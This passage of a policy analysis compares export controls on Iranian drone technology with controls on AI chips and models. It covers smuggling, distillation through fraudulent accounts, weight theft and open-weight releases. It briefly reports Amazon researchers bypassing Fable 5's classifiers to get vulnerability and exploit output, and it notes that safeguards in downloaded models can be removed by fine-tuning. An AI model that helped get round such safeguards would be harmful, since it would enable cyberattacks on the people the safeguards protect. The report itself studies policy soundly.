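No comparable public count exists for Iran or North Korea. South Korean analysts have reported that North Korean researchers used Nvidia gaming graphics cards. This is consistent with the country having few better chips, but it could also reflect only what its scientists choose to publish. The American lists of remote users include all three states, which shows that officials consider rentals a risk. However, the known large rentals involved Chinese customers.

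### Enough to train a model, or only to run one?

The number of chips needed depends on the model and on how long its developer is willing to wait. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for China. Meta reported that it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 H100s. Barnett estimates that leading models in 2026 may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

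| Quantity | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|
| Running one copy of a very large open-weight model | 8 to 16 H200s |
| Limit in the November 2026 rule | 760 H100s |
| Yandex and Sberbank supercomputers, 2021 | 4,500 A100s, equivalent to 1,400 H100s |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 H800s |
| Servers reported shipped from India to Russia, 2024 | Up to 8,900 Nvidia or AMD chips |
| Tencent's rental through Japan | 15,000 Blackwells |
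| Training the largest Llama 3.1 | 16,000 H100s |
| Central estimate of chips smuggled to China, 2024 | 140,000 |

China's reported supply is large enough for several leading training runs, even if the smuggling estimate is double the true figure. Controls may still limit how many models Chinese laboratories can train and how many customers they can serve. For Russia, 10,000 H100s would be near the bottom of Barnett's range. With that many, Russia could probably train a model comparable to DeepSeek-V3 if it had the engineers and could bring enough of the chips together.

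A customer can partly make up for having fewer chips by running them for longer. DeepSeek's reported training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which a customer using 750 H100s, just under the new limit, could match in roughly five months. The Llama run took about 31 million chip-hours and would take the same customer more than four years. The limit therefore blocks the largest training projects but allows useful smaller ones, at least at any one data centre.

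Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight can barely hold one terabyte of model weights, while sixteen leave room to process requests. The servers reportedly shipped to Russia could run hundreds of copies of such a model. Iran or North Korea would need only one or two servers to begin, a purchase small enough for the traders who already supply drone parts to handle.

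## AI models: restricted access, copying and free download

A state with a few servers still needs a model to run on them. If it cannot train a good one from scratch, it can use a hosted model, distil a stronger model into its own, or download an open-weight model. The developer can cut off a hosted model's users at any time and can make distillation harder, but it cannot control a model once someone has downloaded it. Most of the evidence on distillation and open weights concerns Chinese companies, which matter here mainly because Russia, Iran and North Korea can download the models they publish.

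### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was available to the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software.

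Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The order covered foreign people inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

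The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the danger was. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. He said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known.

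Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it had tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is correct, the order did not keep this particular ability from foreign hackers, because they could get it from a Chinese model.

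After two weeks, on 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also rejected harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials early access to important new models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research.

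Anthropic did not announce a way to check nationality, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the company had dealt with the government's concern about foreign users. The order seems to have worked more as pressure on Anthropic to improve its safeguards than as a barrier against any country. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That is plausible, but the government may also have lifted the order because Anthropic had met its demands. Officials also obtained restrictions without an order when, in the same weeks, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of approved customers at the government's request.

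### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the department had the authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States. The deemed-export rule applies only if technology is "released" to them. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and its opinions on rented computing power support the same reading.

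Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. That is awkward for the government's best reply, which is that a user can learn a good deal about a model by collecting enough of its answers.

Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a hacking tool. This argument is stronger for blocking dangerous answers than for blocking all foreign use, unless the developer's filters do not work. Whether they worked was the point in dispute. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and the reversal a week later did not settle the legal question.

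Sanctions already restrict many services to Russia, Iran and North Korea, and leading American developers do not offer their models there. It is harder to recognise users from these countries who get access anyway. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hacking groups linked to Russia, Iran, North Korea and China had used OpenAI's models. OpenAI closed the accounts. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean programmers were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. A developer can close such an account in seconds, but the user may already have another.

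### Protecting the weights from theft

A developer can withdraw a hosted model only while nobody else has the weights. Just Security points out that an adversary who had them could run the model without restrictions, modify it or study it to build a competitor. Meta's first Llama model leaked online in 2023, about a week after the company began a limited release to researchers.

Developers can make the theft of model weights slower and easier to notice. A thief could copy a terabyte of weights in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. Limiting outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed would increase the time to about nine days. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic. But an employee could bypass the network with a portable drive, so developers also have to restrict who can copy the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*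 (2024) listed 38 kinds of attack and proposed five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to resist the most capable states.

North Korea could plausibly steal AI models. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and North Korean programmers already work inside foreign companies under false names. Export controls add little protection against anyone willing to steal. They could also do harm. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights might keep foreign researchers at Anthropic from fixing the problems that worried the government.

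### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers and trains a weaker model on them by adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to give the same answers. If the answers include the strong model's reasoning, the weaker model can also learn how to work through problems, which is why many American developers hide their models' reasoning. The strong model can also remove errors from training data or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The developer needs computing power and engineers who know what to ask, but doesn't need access to the strong model's weights. Distillation works best if the weaker model is already fairly good.

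In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax held more than 13 million of these exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. One network of resellers ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed.

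The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. DeepSeek is thought to have used only 6.4 billion when it trained its R1 model to imitate good answers. CNAS overstates the difference when it writes that each company's share would exceed that figure by orders of magnitude. An equal three-way split would give each company about 8 to 21 times as much, and the actual split was far from equal. That is still a lot of data, and the estimate covers only the campaigns that Anthropic detected and disclosed.

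In a White House memorandum on 23 April 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). Kratsios acknowledged that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, Asia Times reported. The administration promised to share intelligence with American companies and look for ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, but The Next Web described the memorandum as a policy statement without sanctions. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had approved a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

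In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory, which warns other companies but imposes no penalty. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies said the activity dated back to late 2024 and listed the American models each company had targeted.

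Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They are right that it is standard, since developers often distil their own large models into cheaper ones and some sell tools that let customers do the same. Distillation is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The use of fraudulent accounts is harder to defend. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which favours sanctions, concedes that American developers can be accused of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

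Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from distillation. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A joint report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (November 2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

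CNAS shares the committee's concern but explains why the effect is hard to measure. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that the companies keep secret. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming and lag further behind on abstract puzzles, which could result from distillation or from a decision to concentrate on skills that customers pay for. CNAS also argues that the companies would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation did not help them. That is good evidence that they find it useful, but it does not show that it is their main source of progress, so it is safer to describe distillation as one factor among several.

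All six companies in the advisory are Chinese. A Russian laboratory could also try to distil American models, since Russia has experienced AI developers and some advanced chips. Iran and North Korea would find it harder, but they may not need to do it themselves. When a Chinese company distils an American model and publishes the result, anyone can download it and get some of the original model's abilities, but not necessarily its safeguards.

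### Why a release cannot be undone

Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). From then on, anyone could make an exact copy and pass it on. If Moonshot deleted the original files, existing copies would still work, and the company has no list of who has one.

The developer also loses its other means of control. It cannot limit how much someone uses a downloaded model or restore safeguards that the user has removed, as Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* notes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that users can often remove safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on selected examples. Classifiers like those in Fable 5 are even easier to avoid, because they are separate programs that the user can leave out.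 After Amazon found the weakness, Anthropic could fix it for all its users within three weeks. Moonshot could publish a safer version of K3, but it could not make anyone switch to it.

The best open-weight models now come from China and trail the leading closed models by some months. Just Security puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, and Sharma reports that K3 is within one generation of the American frontier by independent measures. With a seven-month lag, the best downloadable model in early December 2026 would be about as good as the leading American models of early May, before Fable 5. This estimate is rough because the lag varies by task, and a model that does well on familiar tests may do worse on new kinds of work.

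### Who is using open-weight models

The clearest case of hostile use is LAMEHUG, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described in July 2025. It used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5 to write commands for searching an infected computer. CERT-UA linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group tied to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could have cut off that access, but not if the hackers had run their own copy of the model.

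Russian companies also build on Qwen. Yandex said in February 2025 that it had used Qwen's weights as the starting point for a version of YandexGPT 5, and T-Bank based its T-Pro models on Qwen. This saved both companies the most expensive part of training. In 2024, the Iranian company Part AI released Dorna, a Persian-language model built on Llama 3, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The best-known North Korean cases involve hosted models, perhaps because American companies can observe and report what happens on their own servers. Nobody can observe downloaded models like this, so the public record probably understates their use in all three countries.

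None of these examples shows an open-weight language model in a Russian, Iranian or North Korean weapon. The evidence of military adoption is better for China. Just Security notes that the Jamestown Foundation has documented dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

### China's draft controls

China may begin to restrict what its companies release. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. The commerce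 ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) explains that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The exemption for public technology is sensible because a licence requirement could not bring back the copies of K3 already released. The simpler procedure for open-source exports suggests that some future releases would need permission. If so, Beijing could delay or stop the publication of a model it considered too valuable or too dangerous, a power that no Western government has over Moonshot or Alibaba.

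Even then, the rules might do little to keep Chinese AI from Russia, Iran or North Korea. The draft does not restrict access to hosted models, and China could license a sale to a friendly government while refusing to release the weights publicly. Much would depend on how officials used their discretion. China's licensing rules for drone engines did not stop the engines from reaching Russia.

### Where controls might still work

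Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is the decision to publish, when one company still holds the weights and officials know whom to ask. Another is the supply of chips for training the next model.

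The United States has so far not restricted the publication of model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that even the repealed AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights. A new rule requiring a license to publish them might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way. An American rule would also not bind Chinese developers, who currently publish the best open-weight models.

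*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that denying access to American models makes matters worse by driving users to Chinese ones. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the June order and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen, and a Japanese laboratory promoted its system as free from the risk of export controls. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also built national models on Qwen. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

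These examples show that Chinese models are a ready alternative, but they are weaker evidence that American restrictions caused the shift. Training a competitive model takes time, so the June order could have affected at most the timing and advertising of Z.ai's release. The growth on OpenRouter began long before the order, and the House committee attributes the adoption of Chinese models in the American economy to their cost, flexibility and near-frontier performance. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models easily, so they probably respond to low prices more than most users do.

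Graylin and Rosenwasser are more persuasive about the drawbacks of an order that applies to everyone. A company in Singapore that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve. They overstate the effect on American laboratories when they write that such a ban locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them.

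They also blame chip controls for pushing China to develop cheaper, open models, and say that the gap has narrowed despite three years of restrictions. Just Security argues that the gap would be smaller without America's advantage in computing power. Both could be partly right, because Chinese developers may have become more efficient while still having too few chips.

American developers already refuse to serve Russia, Iran and North Korea, unlike Singapore, so restrictions aimed only at those three states would not drive away customers. But if more companies worldwide adopt Chinese open-weight models, Chinese developers have more reason to keep improving and publishing them, and the sanctioned states can download them. Restrictions aimed at particular users and dangerous abilities are therefore easier to justify than another general shutdown, though they depend on identifying users better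 than anyone could in June.

### A download compared with a drone licence

Russia paid Iran for the right and the ability to build the Shahed-136. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a finished product for free, but learns much less about how to make it than Russia learned about making the drone.

| | Russia's drone licence | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.75 billion under the contract | Usually free |
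| What the user gets | 6,000 drone kits, blueprints, source code and 600,000 hours of training | Trained weights, usually with software to run them and a technical report |
| Time to first use | About eight months from the first agreement | Hours or days with suitable hardware |
| Making another one | More parts and factory work | Copying a file |
| What the user still lacks | Foreign electronics and machine tools | Hardware, most training data, specialised data and experienced developers |
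| What the supplier can still withhold | Documents, parts and advice | Future models |

A downloaded model has an important advantage over a Geran drone because it can be used for years and copied to a second office the same day, while each Geran needs a new set of parts and flies only once. Smaller models also don't need special hardware. A model with 32 billion weights, compressed to four bits per weight, takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card.

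Alabuga's engineers learned how to build the drone and could then improve it. A team that downloads Moonshot's K3 can fine-tune it for Russian military vocabulary or remove its safeguards, but that does not require the ability to train a successor. The file does not contain Moonshot's training data, its failed experiments or the judgement of the people who ran them. These are the tacit knowledge of AI development, and Moonshot has no training programme like Iran's for people who download its models. To put a model into a weapon, the team would also have to supply its own data and testing, as Russia does with the vision software in its drones.

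A state that relies on downloaded models therefore depends on someone else to publish the next one. This matters more for some tasks than others. A model that translates intercepted messages well in 2026 will probably still do so in 2030. A model that finds flaws in software may lose much of its value within months, because defenders with newer models can find and repair the same flaws first.

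## What the drone and AI cases share and where they differ

The drone record is a good guide to controlling cheap AI hardware, such as the Jetson boards in Russian drones, but a much poorer guide to controlling data-centre chips, which very few companies can make. Controls on model weights would probably work less well than the drone record suggests, because Russia needs new parts for every drone it builds, while a state has to obtain a model's weights only once.

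The table covers the same five questions for the four drone cases and the three AI cases. Most of the evidence on data-centre chips and distillation comes from China, a rich country with its own chip industry and AI laboratories. Iran or North Korea would probably achieve less with either.

| Case | What moved | Through whom | How long it took | What the controls cost the buyer | What stayed scarce |
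|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limbach engine | Engines, then the design and production know-how | Front companies, then a Chinese owner | About five years from smuggled engines to an Iranian copy | Small, irregular supplies; perhaps a shortage until 2019 | Engines in large numbers, until China made them |
| Russian drone factory | Kits, blueprints, source code and training | An Iranian front company | Eight months to first use, about two years to 6,000 drones | No proven delay | Foreign electronics and machine tools |
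| North Korean workers | Labour, and perhaps assembly skills | Russian employers using student visas | No known North Korean factory by December 2026 | Little that is visible | Engines, electronics and tooling |
| Drone parts | Ordinary chips and components | Distributors and traders, mostly in China and Hong Kong | About a year for much of the trade to recover | Higher prices and some worse parts | Advanced sensors and satellite links, at least for Iran |
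| Jetson computer | A small AI computer | Resellers, probably through China | At most 17 months from manufacture to wreckage | Very little | Combat data and engineers to use it |
| Data-centre chips | Servers and rented computing power | Companies in South-East Asia, India and Japan | Weeks or months for large deliveries | High black-market prices in China; unknown elsewhere | The newest chips and the machines that make them |
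| AI models | Access, outputs or weights | Developers, account resellers and public downloads | Hours to download a model some months behind the best | Lost access to the newest hosted models | The next model, training data and experienced developers |

Some trade continued despite the controls in all of these cases, but the resulting shortages were very different. Russia could overcome its shortage of drone electronics by paying more, because many companies sold equivalent parts, but it has been unable to buy, at any price, the machines that make advanced chips. The times in the table are only roughly comparable, since some are measured from a contract and others from the manufacture of a part.

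### Goods below the threshold

Export controls often use a number to separate sensitive goods from ordinary ones. The Shahed-136's small payload kept it out of the missile regime's strictest category, most of its parts fell below the regime's technical thresholds, and the Jetson's score is at most half the threshold in the American chip rule. The drone makers needed less performance than the people who wrote the rules had in mind. Slow drones with mediocre sensors are useful to a country that launches thousands of them, and recognising a target such as a petrol station takes little computing power.

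The threshold for data-centre chips failed for another reason. According to the RAND researcher Lennart Heim, in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *RAND researcher on DeepSeek's real lesson, export control failures* (2025), officials in 2022 set the wrong limit on chip bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data. They knew within a month but took a year to fix it, and meanwhile Nvidia designed chips that obeyed the rule and kept much of the restricted capability. A digest of an interview is a weak source, but the account fits the H800, Nvidia's version of the H100 with slower connections.

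Officials can correct that kind of mistake by changing which chips the rule covers, because one company designs most AI chips and officials can compare its products with the rule.

The United States has tightened some of its export controls on drones and loosened others. According to Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, US missile-technology controls now apply to drones that can fly at least 300 kilometres, whatever they carry. These controls would cover a Shahed, but they bind only those who export under American law. In August 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed its rules for drones with shorter flight times. Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026) reports that the department now controls drones with less than three hours' endurance for anti-terrorism reasons only, and no longer considers how well a drone copes with gusts of wind.

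A well-chosen threshold can also fail if officials cannot or will not inspect the goods, as with the Limbach engines that left China labeled as "cooling units".

Thresholds work best when a dangerous use requires far more of something than ordinary customers need. Training a leading AI model still does, since it takes thousands of chips, but guiding a drone does not. The gap also shrinks for any particular AI ability as developers learn to achieve it with less hardware.

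### China as supplier, route and customer

China made the engines for the Garpiya, passed on Western chips, and supplied the carrier board for at least one of the Jetsons. Of these parts, Western governments have much influence only over the chips.

China's position is different for data-centre chips, because it is the main customer. Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips, so they have little reason to pass many to Russia. That reason not to share would weaken if Chinese manufacturers caught up. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours the controls, says that China cannot reliably make lithography tools, high-bandwidth memory or advanced chip-design software at home. According to American Action Forum, the United States, Europe and Japan together accounted for 89 per cent of the value of chip-making equipment in 2024. No comparable group of countries controls the supply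 of small piston engines.

Chip reselling is not as concentrated as chip manufacturing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls chip smuggling "reportedly widespread" and names Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets. It considers it outdated to view American chips as a permanent chokepoint. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes more moderately that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a temporary chokepoint can still be valuable while it lasts.

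How long it lasts also depends on US policy. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and said a middle path was more likely. A deal that greatly increased China's supply of advanced chips could leave it with more to resell. China and the United States never had as much to bargain over with drone parts.

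In the market for open-weight models China is the leading supplier, so Beijing has more say than Washington over what sanctioned states can download.

### Know-how, and buyers who become producers

Russia gained know-how about the drone from Iranian teachers, and China probably gained know-how about its engine through the purchase of Limbach. AI know-how also moves with people, but users can download a model and benefit from its developers' skill without acquiring that skill themselves. This makes AI easier to obtain than the drone but harder to improve.

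In the drone cases, buyers became producers. Iran copied an engine it had smuggled, and Russia overtook Iran, which had sold it the drone. The closest AI parallel is the Chinese laboratories that have learned from American models and then published their own, though the parallel is loose because those laboratories could already train good models. A Russian company that adapts Alibaba's Qwen is much further from being a producer, since it depends on Alibaba for the expensive part of development.

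Unlike Russia with Iranian drones, no buyer of advanced AI chips has yet become a producer of equally good ones. One reason for the difference is that a drone maker can accept poor parts, such as Russia's short-lived copy of the Iranian engine. Chinese companies can also use inferior chips, but FDD argues that they then need more chips, more electricity and larger data centres to match their American competitors. A government that cares enough about the result may pay for these.

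### How AI weakens some controls and strengthens others

If a control blocked nine tenths of the parts for the Geran and Russia had no other source, Russia could build only a tenth as many drones. The same success rate would mean much less for model weights, because thieves need only one copy. Even if each of 100 independent attempts to copy a model had only a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) finds that controls on software and data have historically fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

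Theft is also only one way to get a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats each route as having a constant chance of success per unit of time, and adds the rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would need four years on average to steal a suitable model, two years to distil one, and one year to get one from a foreign release. The rates are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 a year, which add up to 1.75, so the average wait is 1/1.75 years, or about seven months. Stopping theft altogether would extend the wait to only eight months, while preventing the foreign release would extend it to 16. The calculation assumes that the routes are independent, which they may not be, since a government that fails at one may put more effort into another.

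The same paper explains how a restriction can backfire. In its baseline, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a withheld model, while defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain software, take 1.43 years. Adversaries therefore have the capability for longer than defenders do under a restriction. These figures are assumed, not measured. The paper does not conclude that developers should publish everything, because publication also helps amateurs who would otherwise have no access.

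Hosted models can be withdrawn after release, whereas no company can disable an engine it has sold. The American order of June 2026 took two models offline worldwide for 18 days, by the count in Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Sahara Thunder, by contrast, had 17 months to deliver drone technology to Russia before the US Treasury sanctioned it. The speed is an advantage, but the order cut off everyone who used the two models, and the sanctioned states already had no official access.

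AI models also become outdated faster than drones. Russia was still building ordinary Geran-2s in late 2026, four years after it first used the design, even though faster versions existed. A year's delay would have mattered little for a design that stayed useful this long, but a year's delay in getting a new AI model could matter a great deal to a hacking group. Obsolescence does little to help the controls, though, where an old model is good enough.

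The last difference is that the Shahed has one use, while AI has many. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine. It suggests that because civilian companies drive much of AI's development, military uses could spread quickly and the first country to develop them might not stay ahead for long. Controlling a technology with many uses also hurts more innocent customers, as the worldwide loss of the two models showed.

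It is also harder to tell whether an AI control has worked. Investigators can trace the wreckage of a drone, but a model that helps an intelligence service translate messages leaves none, so failures may stay hidden for much longer.

### Who can adopt a new technology

Two theories from political science help to separate getting a weapon from using it well. One is adoption-capacity theory, which Horowitz developed in a book about how military innovations spread. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary of the book, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training or operations to suit it. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly quotes Horowitz's terms for these requirements, "financial intensity" and "organizational capital". Under the theory, the more of each an innovation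 requires, the more slowly it should spread and the fewer states should adopt it.

The theory explains the Shahed's spread well. Each drone is cheap and needs no pilot, satellite link or runway. An army that already fires missiles can add it with little reorganisation. Even the Houthis could use it, although they still depended on Iran for engines. The theory may also explain why sanctions, which could raise the drone's price, had limited effect. The price was low to begin with, and the organisational demands were small.

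*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, questions the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. It emphasises that the need for industry to make drones, organisation to operate them and infrastructure to support them limits their spread. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) makes a version of this argument for general readers. It calls the necessary support "extremely difficult, expensive, and time-consuming" to develop, and adds that rifle shots or off-the-shelf software could defeat many drones of the time.

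Alabuga's poor start supports Gilli and Gilli's point about industry, because money, blueprints and complete drones did not at first make up for the lack of skilled workers. Their points about organisation and infrastructure apply much better to a reconnaissance drone that stays overhead for a day and sends pictures by satellite than to a drone that follows preset coordinates and never comes back.

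RAND made a similar judgement in *Armed and Dangerous?*, a 2014 report on armed drones. Shephard Media's *Threat of armed UAV proliferation questioned* summarises its view that armed drones were "rarely transformative" and that adversaries were unlikely to use them on a mass scale. The second claim has proved wrong, since Russia, an adversary of the United States, launches thousands a month. RAND was right that other weapons could already do many of the same things, as a Shahed does roughly the job of a cruise missile. But the Shahed's lower price changed the outcome by allowing Russia to do that job far more often.

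CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) made the opposite forecast, which proved more accurate. It called the further spread of drones inevitable and found that American export limits had not significantly slowed it, because buyers could turn to China or Israel. CNAS still expected the United States to be able to slow the spread of sensitive features such as stealth, protected communications and advanced autonomy. Stealth remains much harder to buy, but the Jetson finds suggest that CNAS was too confident about autonomy, at least in its simpler forms.

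Sceptics of a drone revolution in warfare were right about some of the consequences. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) described air warfare as an enduring competition between hiding and finding. Russia fired its first Shaheds a few months after the paper's publication. Large numbers of drones do not by themselves refute the paper, because a weapon can spread widely without changing how wars are won. Anyone who uses the drone record to predict the spread of AI should treat spread and military effect as separate questions.

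Both theories predict that AI adoption will be very uneven. A ministry that wants to translate documents needs a downloaded model, a server and a few technicians. A hacking unit needs little more because its staff already work at computers, so North Korean hackers may adopt AI more easily than the country's army. An autonomous weapon requires test flights, suitable training images and commanders who trust it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees this pattern in the American armed forces, where AI has a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support but physical autonomous systems could be harder to spread. The United States has more money and better access to chips than any sanctioned state.

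These barriers slow the spread of a technology even where export controls fail, but war may lower them. Russia tests its drones in combat every day and can quickly see what works. That gives it an organisational advantage over richer countries at peace.

### RAND's model of falling costs

RAND's later work focuses on the cost of acquisition. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a simple economic model of a regime (a set of rules and the bodies that enforce them) that tries to keep a dangerous AI capability from untrustworthy actors. The model is not specific to Russia, Iran or North Korea.

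Each actor tries to acquire the capability if it is worth more to them than it would cost. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring. Those enforcing the controls will tolerate access for only some of these actors, so they have to stop a growing number of others. At some point this may take more enforcement than they can sustain, so controls can weaken even if nobody relaxes them.

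Suppose a control raises the cost of reproducing a capability from $100 million to $200 million. A government that values the capability at $1 billion will still pay, and a group that values it at $20 million would not have paid even the original price. The control changes the decision only for actors who value the capability at between $100 million and $200 million. This is what Sytsma means by saying that such tools affect actors near the "adoption margin". Russia may be well above that margin for drone parts because it is fighting a war, which would help explain why higher prices did not stop it from buying them.

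According to Sytsma, a control regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them, so collapse is not inevitable. But Sytsma expects export controls and rules on cloud access to contain the spread of AI only for a limited period. Governments can lengthen that period by choosing enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors to watch rises.

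Checking every distributor of the ordinary chips used in drones becomes more expensive with each new trader. A location check built into Nvidia's AI chips would cost much less for each additional buyer, because the same system could check every buyer's chips. Cutting a customer off from a supplier is also cheap when no other supplier is worth buying from.

Sytsma wants governments to use the time to develop defences and to control the other things someone needs to cause harm with an AI capability. That is good advice for dealing with a small group that has a model but lacks materials. Such controls offer less protection from Russia, which already has explosives, airframes and launch crews for its autonomous drones. They may work better against North Korea, which would still need engines and electronics in large quantities.

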